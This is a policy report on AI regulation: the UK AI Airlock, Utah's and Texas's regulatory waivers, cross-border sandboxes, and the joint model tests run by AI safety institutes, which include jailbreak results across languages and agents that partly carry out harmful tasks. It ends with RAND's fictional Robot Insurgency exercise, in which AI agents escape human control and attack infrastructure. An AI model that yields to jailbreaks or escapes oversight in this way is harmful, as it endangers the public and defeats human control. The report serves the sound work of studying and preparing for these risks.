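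Numan's case showed how a product can gradually cross the same line without a fault. General advice about diet seemed harmless to the workshop participants, but they became less comfortable once the product also remembered a person's symptoms, explained that person's blood results and worked inside a clinical service. Each feature might pass as wellness support when its developer adds it, but the combination might not. Participants gave weight to disclaimers when they considered products in the abstract, but when they had an actual scenario they looked at what the product did.

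Several of the other cases dealt with changes to a device after approval. The proposed solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future updates and the tests each must pass, so that an Approved Body need not reassess the device every time. Safe Summarisation's plan covered changes to the model's instructions and replacement of the model itself. An update would stop if measures such as the hallucination rate missed their thresholds.

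Choosing the thresholds was harder. Eye2Gene deals with diseases so rare that a change in its accuracy could matter to patients long before it was statistically detectable, and genetic tests often cannot confirm which diagnosis was right. Octopath detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If so, a benchmark based on agreement with pathologists would count some correct answers as errors.

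PANProfiler's developer compared two versions of its software. The new version performed better and had the same purpose and risk class, but the company found no clear guidance on whether this was a "significant" change. DeepX pointed out that a change outside the software can also be significant. For example, if a clinic stops asking a doctor to confirm each result, the risk to the patient changes even though the software is the same.

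MHRA made 31 recommendations, including clearer guidance on when software becomes a medical device and on change plans. While it was writing them, draft regulations appeared that would give change plans a legal basis, but only for devices that an Approved Body oversees, which excludes PANProfiler. An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found participants happy with the process but impatient for guidance. Their impatience seems fair after two years, since MHRA does not treat the phase 2 report as formal guidance either. The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026. MHRA expects the findings so far and the recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare to shape its priorities.

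The Airlock also exposed a difference between national frameworks that is unrelated to AI. Great Britain still regulates devices under rules inherited from older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU regulations. MHRA notes that manufacturers used to the EU system tend to consult the newer EU guidance on significant changes, although the older guidance remains relevant in Great Britain. Even a careful company could therefore use the wrong guidance for part of the United Kingdom when preparing an update.

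DeepX came closest to asking directly about interoperability. Britain has little data on how the company's software performs on some skin tones, and DeepX wanted to know whether data from abroad could fill the gap. Workshop participants discussed the question but did not settle it. International alignment was among the five challenges that applicants to the second phase chose most often, so other applicants probably had the same problem.

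### The AI Growth Lab

The Airlock can recommend changing a rule but cannot suspend it for a test. The government wants the AI Growth Lab to be able to suspend rules for tests across the economy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on the plan between October 2025 and January 2026. *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposed "targeted regulatory modifications" with safeguards and monitoring. The lab would cover areas of regulation reserved to the UK Parliament, leaving Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to decide about the areas they control.

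So far the government has launched only a milder version, an advisory Growth Lab announced in June 2026 and starting with legal services. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, four regulators, including those for solicitors and for personal data, will advise companies together. Legal requirements stay the same, and taking part is not an endorsement. This is close to the EU's approach but does not offer its protection from fines.

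The stronger version needs an Act of Parliament. In a written answer of 5 June, a minister still said that the Growth Lab "would be" a cross-economy sandbox (UK Parliament, 2026). According to the UK Government's July guidance for businesses, ministers would seek the necessary powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill. They could then modify or suspend legislation for approved companies while those companies tested products on the live market, and could make the change permanent if the test went well. The bill would go much further than the Financial Conduct Authority's waivers did, but it could not change the rules British companies face when they export.

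### How Utah suspends a rule

Utah can already relax its rules for individual companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company and the relevant state agencies. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty, or set other terms for the particular technology. Every rule that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies.

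To apply, a company must show that it has the skill and money to run the test responsibly, that the likely benefit to consumers may outweigh the risks, that it has a plan for monitoring those risks, and that the test is suitably small. The office then negotiates terms with the agency whose rules are at issue. The agreement specifies how many and what kind of people may use the product, where they may use it, and what safeguards apply. As enacted in 2024, the law limited an agreement to 12 months, with one possible extension of the same length.

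In return, the company has to keep records, report to the office as agreed, and immediately report any incident that harms consumers or breaches their privacy. The office can remove it from the programme at any time. The stated purpose of the arrangement is to let Utah's legislators use what the office learns to decide whether the rule should change for everyone.

The boldest use of these powers is in medicine. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions in Utah for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Those renewals continue treatment that a doctor chose, while Nolla's AI chooses the initial treatment itself from a short list of medications applied to the skin.

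Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but the state relaxes this rule for the pilot in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Suppose the AI sometimes fails to ask about pregnancy, which rules out certain acne creams. If this happens with patient 80, the physician can refuse the prescription. Patient 300 may have used the cream for some days before the physician notices. With patient 3,000, someone finds the mistake only if the case is in that week's sample or the patient complains.

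The number of patients in each stage also limits what Utah can conclude. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Finding none among 500 would lower that upper limit to roughly 0.6%. That may well be good enough for a mild cream, but it would be a poor basis for moving on to drugs that can kill. Repeated mistakes of one kind should show up early, but rare ones probably won't, and by the time there are enough patients to reveal them, physicians review only some of the cases.

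### Texas and the proposed federal sandbox

Texas set up a broader programme in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can admit a company for up to 36 months, during which the attorney general may not act against the company for breaching waived laws. Companies report every quarter on how the system performs, how they are reducing its risks and what users think of it. The waivers cannot cover the Act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI developed to encourage people to harm themselves. The longer period gives rare problems more time to appear but also exposes more people to them.

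A state cannot waive federal law. Utah can relax its own rules on who prescribes, but a federal regulator could still treat prescribing software as a medical device and demand evidence that it works. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal rules. The agencies responsible for those rules would assess each request. Waivers would last two years and be renewable for up to ten years in total. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

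A federal waiver would not replace a state one, so a company that wanted an AI to prescribe nationwide might need both the federal waiver and an agreement with each state. Utah's decision about acne, for example, does not bind Idaho's medical board.

### The dispute over waivers

Critics object that a waiver removes a protection before anyone knows what harm will follow. When Cruz introduced his bill, the consumer group Public Citizen complained that it would make public safety optional. People who buy or use the product during a test may not have chosen to take part, and the company benefits from the waiver even if they end up worse off.

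Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, raised the same worry in the British Parliament on 26 March, when he asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that the Growth Lab could never modify (Hansard, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the lab would have safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Regulating for Growth Bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth, without undermining core objectives such as safety. Regulators would then also have to consider growth when deciding whether to end a promising test.

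Supporters answer that old rules can block new technology without protecting anyone. The Department for Business & Trade's *UK to become world's fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up* gives the example of ships without crews, since much of maritime law was written long before they existed. Ocean Infinity, which operates such ships, argues that regulation has not kept up and that it needs a quick way to prove its systems in the real world. Keeping a rule can also cause harm that incident reports do not record, such as the months a patient may wait to see a dermatologist.

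The supporters are right that some harms and benefits appear only in use. One of TORTUS's safeguards looked effective until the company tried it with real doctors. But TORTUS learned this without a waiver, by running its software alongside normal care. A government should probably ask for that kind of test first and suspend a rule only to learn what such a test cannot show, such as whether patients follow a prescription that no doctor has discussed with them.

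Utah's stages are much better suited to harms that appear quickly and can be undone. A rash from a cream, for example, is visible within days, and the patient can stop using it, but bias in a program that screens job applicants might take years to find, and the people it rejected may never learn why. The physician's approval in the first stage largely answers the objection, because a human still makes the final decision. The objection becomes stronger as the checks loosen, so the evidence for moving from one stage to the next deserves more attention than the original waiver.

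### What would be useful to a regulator elsewhere?

A regulator in Canada or Germany could use the Airlock's methods. It could plant errors in medical reports to see if an automated checker finds them, or run a note-taking program alongside real consultations and count how often it adds a diagnosis of its own. It could also use the Airlock's list of gaps, because several are in international standards that manufacturers follow in many countries. If the main standard on medical device risk is vague about hallucinations, that is a problem for Canadian regulators as well as British ones.

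The scores carry over to other countries much less well. The MHRA did not verify the data behind them, whereas an AI Act exit report, despite its limits, comes from the authority that supervised the project. SmartGuideline's zero hallucinations also meant that its answers were faithful to British guidelines, so a Toronto hospital using the program could receive an accurate summary of British rather than Canadian advice.

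Utah can offer a record of what happened to patients when an AI made the decision, which the Airlock cannot. A foreign regulator could learn how often and why physicians overruled the AI, and what side effects followed. It would need the details as well as the totals, because a low error rate may be largely due to the short list of creams or to the physician who caught the mistakes. It would also need to know how often doctors make similar mistakes with similar patients, in order to judge whether the AI is better or worse than the care it replaces.

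A foreign authority could not use Utah's agreement as an approval. The agreement records that one state was willing to suspend its rule on certain conditions, and a country that reserves prescribing for doctors would have to decide under its own law whether to do the same. A long run without reported harm would not be enough to decide this, because physicians check only a sample after the 500th patient. The physicians' decisions on the first 100 patients would be more informative, especially the prescriptions they refused. In its leaflet on the planned British sandboxes, the UK Government promises to share the lessons openly, and it would be useful to include a list of such refusals.

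## Attempts to test products and models across borders

A regulator that reads another country's sandbox report relies on a test it did not design. Authorities from different countries have only occasionally tested the same product or model together. Financial regulators were the first to try joint testing, with companies' products, and government institutes that evaluate AI have since tried it with AI models. Singapore runs a programme with companies from many countries, but only Singapore's own authorities are involved.

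### Financial products in several sandboxes at once

In 2018 Britain's FCA consulted on a "global sandbox", in which a firm could test a product in several countries. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of financial regulators, took up the idea in January 2019, and 17 of its members joined a pilot. Firms applied separately to each regulator rather than to a single new sandbox, and each regulator judged them by the criteria of its own domestic sandbox. A firm then needed a test plan that satisfied all the regulators.

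The regulators received 44 applications, admitted eight firms and ran no tests. According to GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020), firms filed four to six applications on average, and some filed as many as 14. Several could not find the partners they needed abroad, mainly sellers of compliance software, who could often enter a sandbox only together with a regulated financial firm. The regulators had also assumed that everyone knew what "cross-border testing" meant, but some applicants only wanted an introduction to the regulator in a new market.

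The 23 regulators in the next round, which opened in October 2020, prepared better. Firms filled in one online form for all of them, a published guide explained what each regulator could offer, and a lead regulator handled contact with each firm. Firms had to apply in more than one jurisdiction and give their reasons for choosing each (GFIN, 2020). Many still applied widely. Of the 38 applicants, about 30 chose the FCA and about as many chose the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

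Nine firms planned a test, and two carried one out in the second half of 2021. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) describes both. Software from Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, searches companies' published documents for signs of misconduct or crisis. The securities regulators of Ontario, Alberta, Quebec and British Columbia tested it, so this test crossed only provincial borders. BR-AG, a Polish company, developed a template for reporting sustainability risks and worked with regulators from Lithuania, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Bermuda.

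Both products were tools for regulators, and neither company was lending money or selling insurance to the public. GFIN notes that many participating jurisdictions did not require a licence for regulatory software, which made cross-border testing easier. The products that reached a live test were therefore those least affected by differences in financial law.

A firm offering loans would have faced those differences directly. Some regulators accepted unlicensed firms into their sandboxes and others did not. GFIN had said it would not harmonise anyone's rules, so each country a firm added to its application added a regulator that might reject it. If a firm had a 50% chance of satisfying each of four regulators, and they decided independently, it would satisfy all four about one time in 16.

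The regulators also underestimated the work. Lead regulators had to coordinate firms and colleagues across time zones, often without the data analysts and IT experts they needed. The participants began planning the tests without an agreement on sharing data or protecting confidential information, and GFIN thinks that having one would have prevented delays. In the Bedrock test, they were still discussing how to judge the product after they had chosen it. GFIN praises the software for doing in seconds what takes an expert several hours, but gives no error rate, so a regulator outside Canada would learn little about whether to trust the software's warnings.

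### Singapore's testers and the applications they test

Singapore ran a pilot in which regulators did none of the testing. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and its tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed it.

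The pilot tested whole applications instead of the models inside them. A hospital chatbot may run on a model that does well in general safety tests and still give a wrong dose because it looked up an outdated guideline. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* found that testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications meant for outside users. Most built a set of questions for the particular use, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual cases. The foundation recommends checking the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, because the answer may not show where a mistake began.

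Such tests are more relevant to the company than a general benchmark, but their results are harder to use elsewhere. In a later test, the technology arm of a Thai bank had its internal chatbot examined in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. As with the AI Airlock's scores, a German regulator would learn almost nothing from the result about the same model in a German bank.

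The pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 12 places, according to AI Verify Foundation (2026). That total appears to include the original 17, since the foundation presented 13 newer cases at the same time.

No authority supervises the tests in this programme, so despite its name it is not a regulatory sandbox in the usual sense. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay between the company and its tester. A regulator sees them only if one of the two asks for this and the regulator agrees. Singapore's regulators may take part, at least as observers, but a company can refuse to have them there. Participants publish how they tested and what difficulties they had, but not the results.

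The rules do not provide for foreign regulators to accept the results. Even Singapore's regulators are not expected to offer certification or legal certainty. A company can show its results to a regulator abroad, which would have to decide for itself how far to rely on them.

Mutual recognition of AI tests would require a common method, testers both sides consider competent, and a legal commitment to count the result. Singapore is working on the first two. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot wanted any two testers to reach the same outcome on the same system. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard covers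 benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Singapore also began accrediting testing firms on 14 October 2026, starting with five, as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*. The accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of test in which a firm has proved its competence. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation does not guarantee that the systems a firm has tested are safe. The foundation alone grants it, so foreign authorities have no duty to trust an accredited firm.

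Singapore and the US standards agency, NIST, have mapped their voluntary AI frameworks onto each other. The AI Verify Foundation says this helps companies working in both countries. A company can use the mapping to find the American recommendation that corresponds to a Singaporean one, but the United States has still made no legal commitment to accept tests done in Singapore.

### The institutes' joint tests of AI models

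AI safety institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of them, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain now coordinates the network, which has published three joint testing exercises.

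| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and a multilingual test in 14 languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore ran it, with input from other members |
| Second | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful and harmless requests in ten languages | Singapore (lead), Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
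| Third, results in July 2025 | Two unnamed models in the main fraud and data-leak tests | Agents facing fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and cybersecurity tasks | The same nine, led by Singapore and Britain |

The institutes used all three exercises mainly to study how to test models, and treated the models' scores as secondary. The exercises are unusually good evidence on whether one authority could rely on another's results, because the institutes were looking for why their results differed.

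### Why one model got different scores

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same maths problems to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Britain's institute reported 94.8% correct answers, America's 96.4% and Singapore's 89.9%.

To find out why their results differed, the three institutes exchanged code and records of the model's answers and read through them together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the difference to two settings. All three institutes had asked the model to reason step by step before it answered, but they had set different limits on the length of its output, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways.

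If the output limit cuts the model off in the middle of its reasoning, there is no final answer to mark. If the right answer is 18 and the model writes "18 dollars", software that recognises only a bare number will mark it wrong. After the institutes aligned their settings, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, raising its score to 96.2%. More than 60% of the apparent mistakes had therefore come from the test. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, perhaps because Britain had put different worked examples in its prompt.

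On a reading test, the American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3, a difference that debugging could not remove. The Americans had refined detailed instructions and asked the model to reason first, while the other two gave it basic instructions. Neither approach is wrong, since careful prompting shows more of what a model can do in skilled hands and basic prompting is probably closer to what an ordinary user gets. If a law required a score of 80, the model would pass the American institute's test and fail the British one.

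The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across different prompts and registering the method before a test begins. They could resolve the maths discrepancy fairly easily because the model and the questions were public. With a company's unreleased model, or with questions about making weapons, they might not be free to share the kind of records that revealed the cause.

### Translation and the law behind a question

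For the second exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 requests and judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

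A translated test did not always measure the same thing as the original. Canada's institute translated requests into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests intended to be malicious were not malicious under Canadian law. An institute in Hong Kong could therefore have reported a different safety score for the same answers to the same requests.

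The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a file reader or a payment program. The institutes therefore had to translate parts of the tools' code as well. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool, or the other way round. An agent might then search for a customer the tool had no record of under that name. Failures caused by the translation could therefore look like a weakness of the agent in that language.

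*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of its agent tasks on average and the other 23%. These low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such an execution failure. A regulator would want to distinguish these failures from unsafe actions, such as sending a customer's bank details to a thief.

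South Korea's institute varied one model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, in 11 steps and ran the test five times at each, but found no significant difference. The main results were less robust because they came from a single run of 156 tasks per language for each model. A gap of two percentage points between languages was only about three tasks.

### Who marks the answers?

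Like Philips in the AI Airlock, the institutes used a language model as a judge. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In these disagreements, the tested model had typically opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the judge, unlike the human graders, treated the warning as sufficient.

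Agents were harder to grade. In the third exercise, one judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed these agents because they had partly complied, while some judges passed them because they had not finished. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin they were stricter. An institute that relied on the judges alone could therefore be wrong about which languages had the weakest safeguards.

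The human graders did not always agree either. One question was whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Countries with different privacy rules could reasonably give different answers, and better grading software would not change that. The countries would have to agree on the answer beforehand or report separate scores.

Most participants also depended on others to run the tests. Singapore's institute ran the main tests in the second exercise and the fraud and data-leak tests in the third. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the third exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya's institute translated and graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek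 and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya's institute ran a model in any of the exercises.

Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to a test does not give an institute the ability to conduct one. Their evidence comes from published documents, which may leave out institutes' private work. Still, an institute that cannot rerun a test has to trust whoever ran it, which would be a more serious weakness in a crisis, when a government needs its own assessment quickly. Some institutes were less dependent than others, as Australia and Japan repeated parts of the second exercise themselves, and France and South Korea ran their own variations in the third.

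In these exercises, the institutes compared results and improved their methods. But no product's approval depended on a score, and no government committed to accepting another's findings, so the exercises did not amount to mutual recognition.

### What would a shared AI sandbox need?

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* proposes that European authorities share the technical part of their sandboxes. It outlines an open-source program, the Sandbox Configurator, that would assemble a testing environment for a particular system. Authorities could exchange configurations while each still interpreted the law for itself. The proposal is for the EU, where member states can already run joint sandboxes under a common statute, but the same arrangement could work elsewhere. A shared configuration would have prevented the mismatch in the maths test, because all three institutes would have used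 the same output limit and marking software.

Faveri and colleagues are more cautious about timing. Their five-year roadmap for governments leaves cross-border integration to the last two years, after work on common standards and systems for verifying compliance has begun. GFIN's experience supports doing this groundwork first. It invited companies to take part and only later found that the regulators needed agreements with each other. After its pilot, GFIN also expected most future tests to run in one country after another, because simultaneous tests were so much work for everyone.

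Using the same software would not remove the legal obstacles. Suppose health regulators in three countries want to jointly test the hypothetical assistant that suggests drug doses to hospital pharmacists before it goes on sale.

No authority would be in charge of the whole test. Each regulator can permit only what its own law allows, so one might let pharmacists follow the assistant's suggestions while another required a doctor to approve every dose. The two hospitals would then be testing different things. If the assistant made a dangerous mistake in one country, that country's regulator could stop the test there but could only ask the others to do the same. A lead regulator on GFIN's model could pass on the request but not enforce it.

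Liability would be just as divided between countries. The company would need to know which courts could hear a patient's claim and whether following one regulator's advice would help its defence in another country. Regulators could agree on which of them gives the advice, but they generally cannot change the liability law courts apply.

Confidentiality could keep the regulators from comparing their findings. A company might show its failed tests to one regulator but object to sharing them with two others, especially if one of them were in a country with broad rules on public access to official documents. GFIN's remedy, an agreement on data and confidentiality before planning starts, seems sensible, but it would still have to comply with each authority's secrecy and disclosure laws.

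Patient records are the hardest part. EU law allows personal data to leave the EU only under certain conditions, and other countries have their own restrictions. The regulators could avoid moving the records by running the same test separately in each country and exchanging only the scores. But in the maths test, the scores did not show what had gone wrong, and the institutes found out by reading the model's answers. The dosing assistant's answers might contain patients' ages, diagnoses and medicines. Synthetic records would be easier to share if all three regulators accepted them as evidence, but the AI Airlock found that British device law does not settle whether they count.

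## RAND's exercises on a loss of control over AI agents

The institutes that tested Llama had time to find out why their maths scores differed because nobody was in danger, but in a crisis governments may have only days to agree on what has happened and who is responsible. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has built a series of tabletop exercises around invented AI crises. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, humans lose control of AI agents, which spread through the world's computer networks and attack infrastructure.

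*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency and explains most of the design choices, so readers can see how the design influenced the findings.

### From a research question to a two-hour meeting

RAND's researchers expect American policy on advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), to develop mainly through crises. AGI is often defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. The researchers argue that its effects could be so large and so hard to predict that the government is unlikely to deal with most of them by making rules beforehand. To help the government prepare, they ask of each invented crisis which issues players need to settle, what capabilities they wish they had, and which playbooks someone should write in advance.

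The format comes from RAND's older "Day After" exercises, which RAND used to study nuclear proliferation and then, in the 1990s, attacks on information systems. In the exercise behind RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, people from telecommunications and information-systems companies played alongside senior security officials. The players in Robot Insurgency came from government, universities and research organisations, although cooperation with companies turned out to be one of the things they wanted most.

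In the AGI version, players enter a crisis already under way, advise the president, and advise again after the situation changes. The facilitator then asks how their first advice looks in hindsight. Some groups also try backcasting, working out what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead. Players assume that technology, politics and the weak points of infrastructure are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them. Robot Insurgency was set even closer, in late 2025 or early 2026, for groups that began playing in spring 2025. A near date lets players use what they know about existing agencies and laws. However, they can only ask for an institution that does not exist yet, such as a joint American and Chinese centre for AI emergencies, and cannot try it out.

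Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can recruit busy people and repeat the scenario with different groups. But if briefings take half an hour, a group of 12 has an average of seven or eight minutes per person to discuss a deadly attack, its culprit, the military response and the protection of the power grid. The group can discover in that time that a plan is missing, but it can't write one.

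Ten to 16 players play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the president in an emergency. Each represents the interests of an assigned post but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The players discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up.

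RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that recommended mobilising against China gets the same news in the second turn as a group that asked Beijing for help. The exercise is not a wargame by the Ministry of Defence's definition, because the players' decisions do not influence later events. The fixed script makes the four runs easier to compare, but no group experiences the consequences of its own first advice.

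### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

The crisis starts with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. American intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide but cannot establish who is behind them. Players consider whether to take military action against states that may be involved and whether to shut down digital systems to contain AI agents and limit the economic damage.

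RAND withholds the attacker's identity so that it can study two dangers with one scenario. A state could be using AI agents to carry out the attack, or the agents could be acting on their own. In the first turn, players have to advise the president without knowing which is the case. However, they know the exercise is about AGI, so they may suspect a rogue AI sooner than real officials would.

The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals. The players review their earlier recommendations and decide what to advise now.

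*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Under that definition, a government might have to decide whether it faces a loss of control while the evidence is still mixed. Players of Robot Insurgency don't have to make this decision, because they are uncertain in one turn and have an official answer in the next.

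Throughout the exercise, a dedicated notetaker records what players say they need and what their discussion implies they need. RAND analysts who watched then compare the notes from different runs and sort them under the three research questions. For example, they list the question "Who did this?" as a key issue, the ability to trace an AI agent to its owner as a capability, and a plan for quickly arranging international cooperation as a playbook.

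This procedure preserves useful remarks that a busy player might never turn into a formal recommendation, but it also makes some conclusions partly the analysts' own. Someone who listens for missing capabilities will usually find some, and the lists would show little of the views of a group that thought the existing arrangements were adequate. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response, so a reader cannot tell a narrow majority from near agreement.

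### The right response depends on the culprit

In all four runs, players tried to work out who had attacked. The response they preferred and the role they wanted China to play both depended on who they thought had attacked.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, respond forcefully and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
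| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The conflict is mostly about China. A coalition against terrorists and a joint lockdown of networks both need China's help, so neither is compatible with a rapid mobilisation against it. The coalition and the lockdown could probably go ahead together, although the coalition may take weeks to negotiate and the lockdown has to start at once.

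The president might send warships towards Taiwan on the second day, then learn on the seventh that the attacker is an AI agent that nobody controls. The United States would then need Chinese officials to disconnect infected data centres and share records of the agent's behaviour. After watching American ships approach for five days, those officials might think the claim about a rogue agent was a pretext for getting into their networks.

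The opposite mistake is also dangerous. If the US government wrongly assumes that an AI has escaped, it may tell China which power stations have failed and how. If China was behind the attack, its commanders would then learn which parts of it worked. Waiting for better evidence avoids both mistakes, but if there is a rogue agent, it has another week to spread.

The international response therefore depends on attribution, or identifying whoever is responsible, because the government cannot decide whom to ask for help until it has at least a working answer. Players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they wanted ways to deter this. Even if a rogue agent were responsible, the United States might be asking China for help while warning it not to exploit the crisis.

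To determine who was responsible, players wanted to know not only whether AI agents had carried out the attack, but also who had built or owned them and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, its engineers might know better than anyone how to stop them. But the Chinese government would have a strong reason to keep quiet if it expected the United States to treat an accident as an act of war. An American company whose agents had escaped would face a similar choice, because disclosing the escape could expose it to lawsuits.

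Other governments would also have to believe the answer. In the exercise, the organisers announce it at the start of the second turn and the players accept it. In a real crisis, the proof might depend on intercepted messages that American agencies were unwilling to share. Japan or France could have its own victims, and its investigators could blame someone else. By contrast, the institutes that tested Llama could compare their records openly because the model and the questions were public.

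Players in every run suggested investing in faster analysis and attribution of AI attacks. They were unsure who should do the work, because much of the expertise is in private companies. The government would also need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks. Many of those owners would be abroad in this scenario, so the evidence for attribution would depend on foreign cooperation.

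### What players would do whoever was responsible

Because attribution could take time, players looked for "no-regret" responses, which would be right whoever had attacked. They settled on:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

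Stronger defences fit the description best. Officials could regret isolating a data centre if it turns out to be clean and a hospital has lost access to its records for two days. The hospital may also be in another country. In the earlier example of the dosing assistant, officials in country B could isolate the data centre to protect their own networks and, perhaps unknowingly, cut off the service for pharmacists in country C.

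A back channel to Beijing arguably belongs on the list too. Players in all four runs wanted to set one up before any crisis, so that both sides would know the threat and could coordinate against a rogue agent. The channel would be at least as useful if China had launched the attack, since enemies also need a quick way to talk, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow showed.

Players doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown of connected machines. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest ones, but nobody knew which ones those were. The government would first have to find out what machines were in use and then get help from the companies that made and ran them, and foreign companies made many of the robots. Some players thought that shutdown switches would have to be physical, because a software command might not work on a compromised machine. A switch that can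 stop every delivery robot in a city would also be valuable to an attacker, and two groups discussed the security and civil-rights problems of putting such switches in many products.

The players also did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. This may partly reflect who took part. RAND reports inviting people from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies, but does not mention Homeland Security. That department's staff might not have had a ready answer, but they would have known better than most what the government had already prepared.

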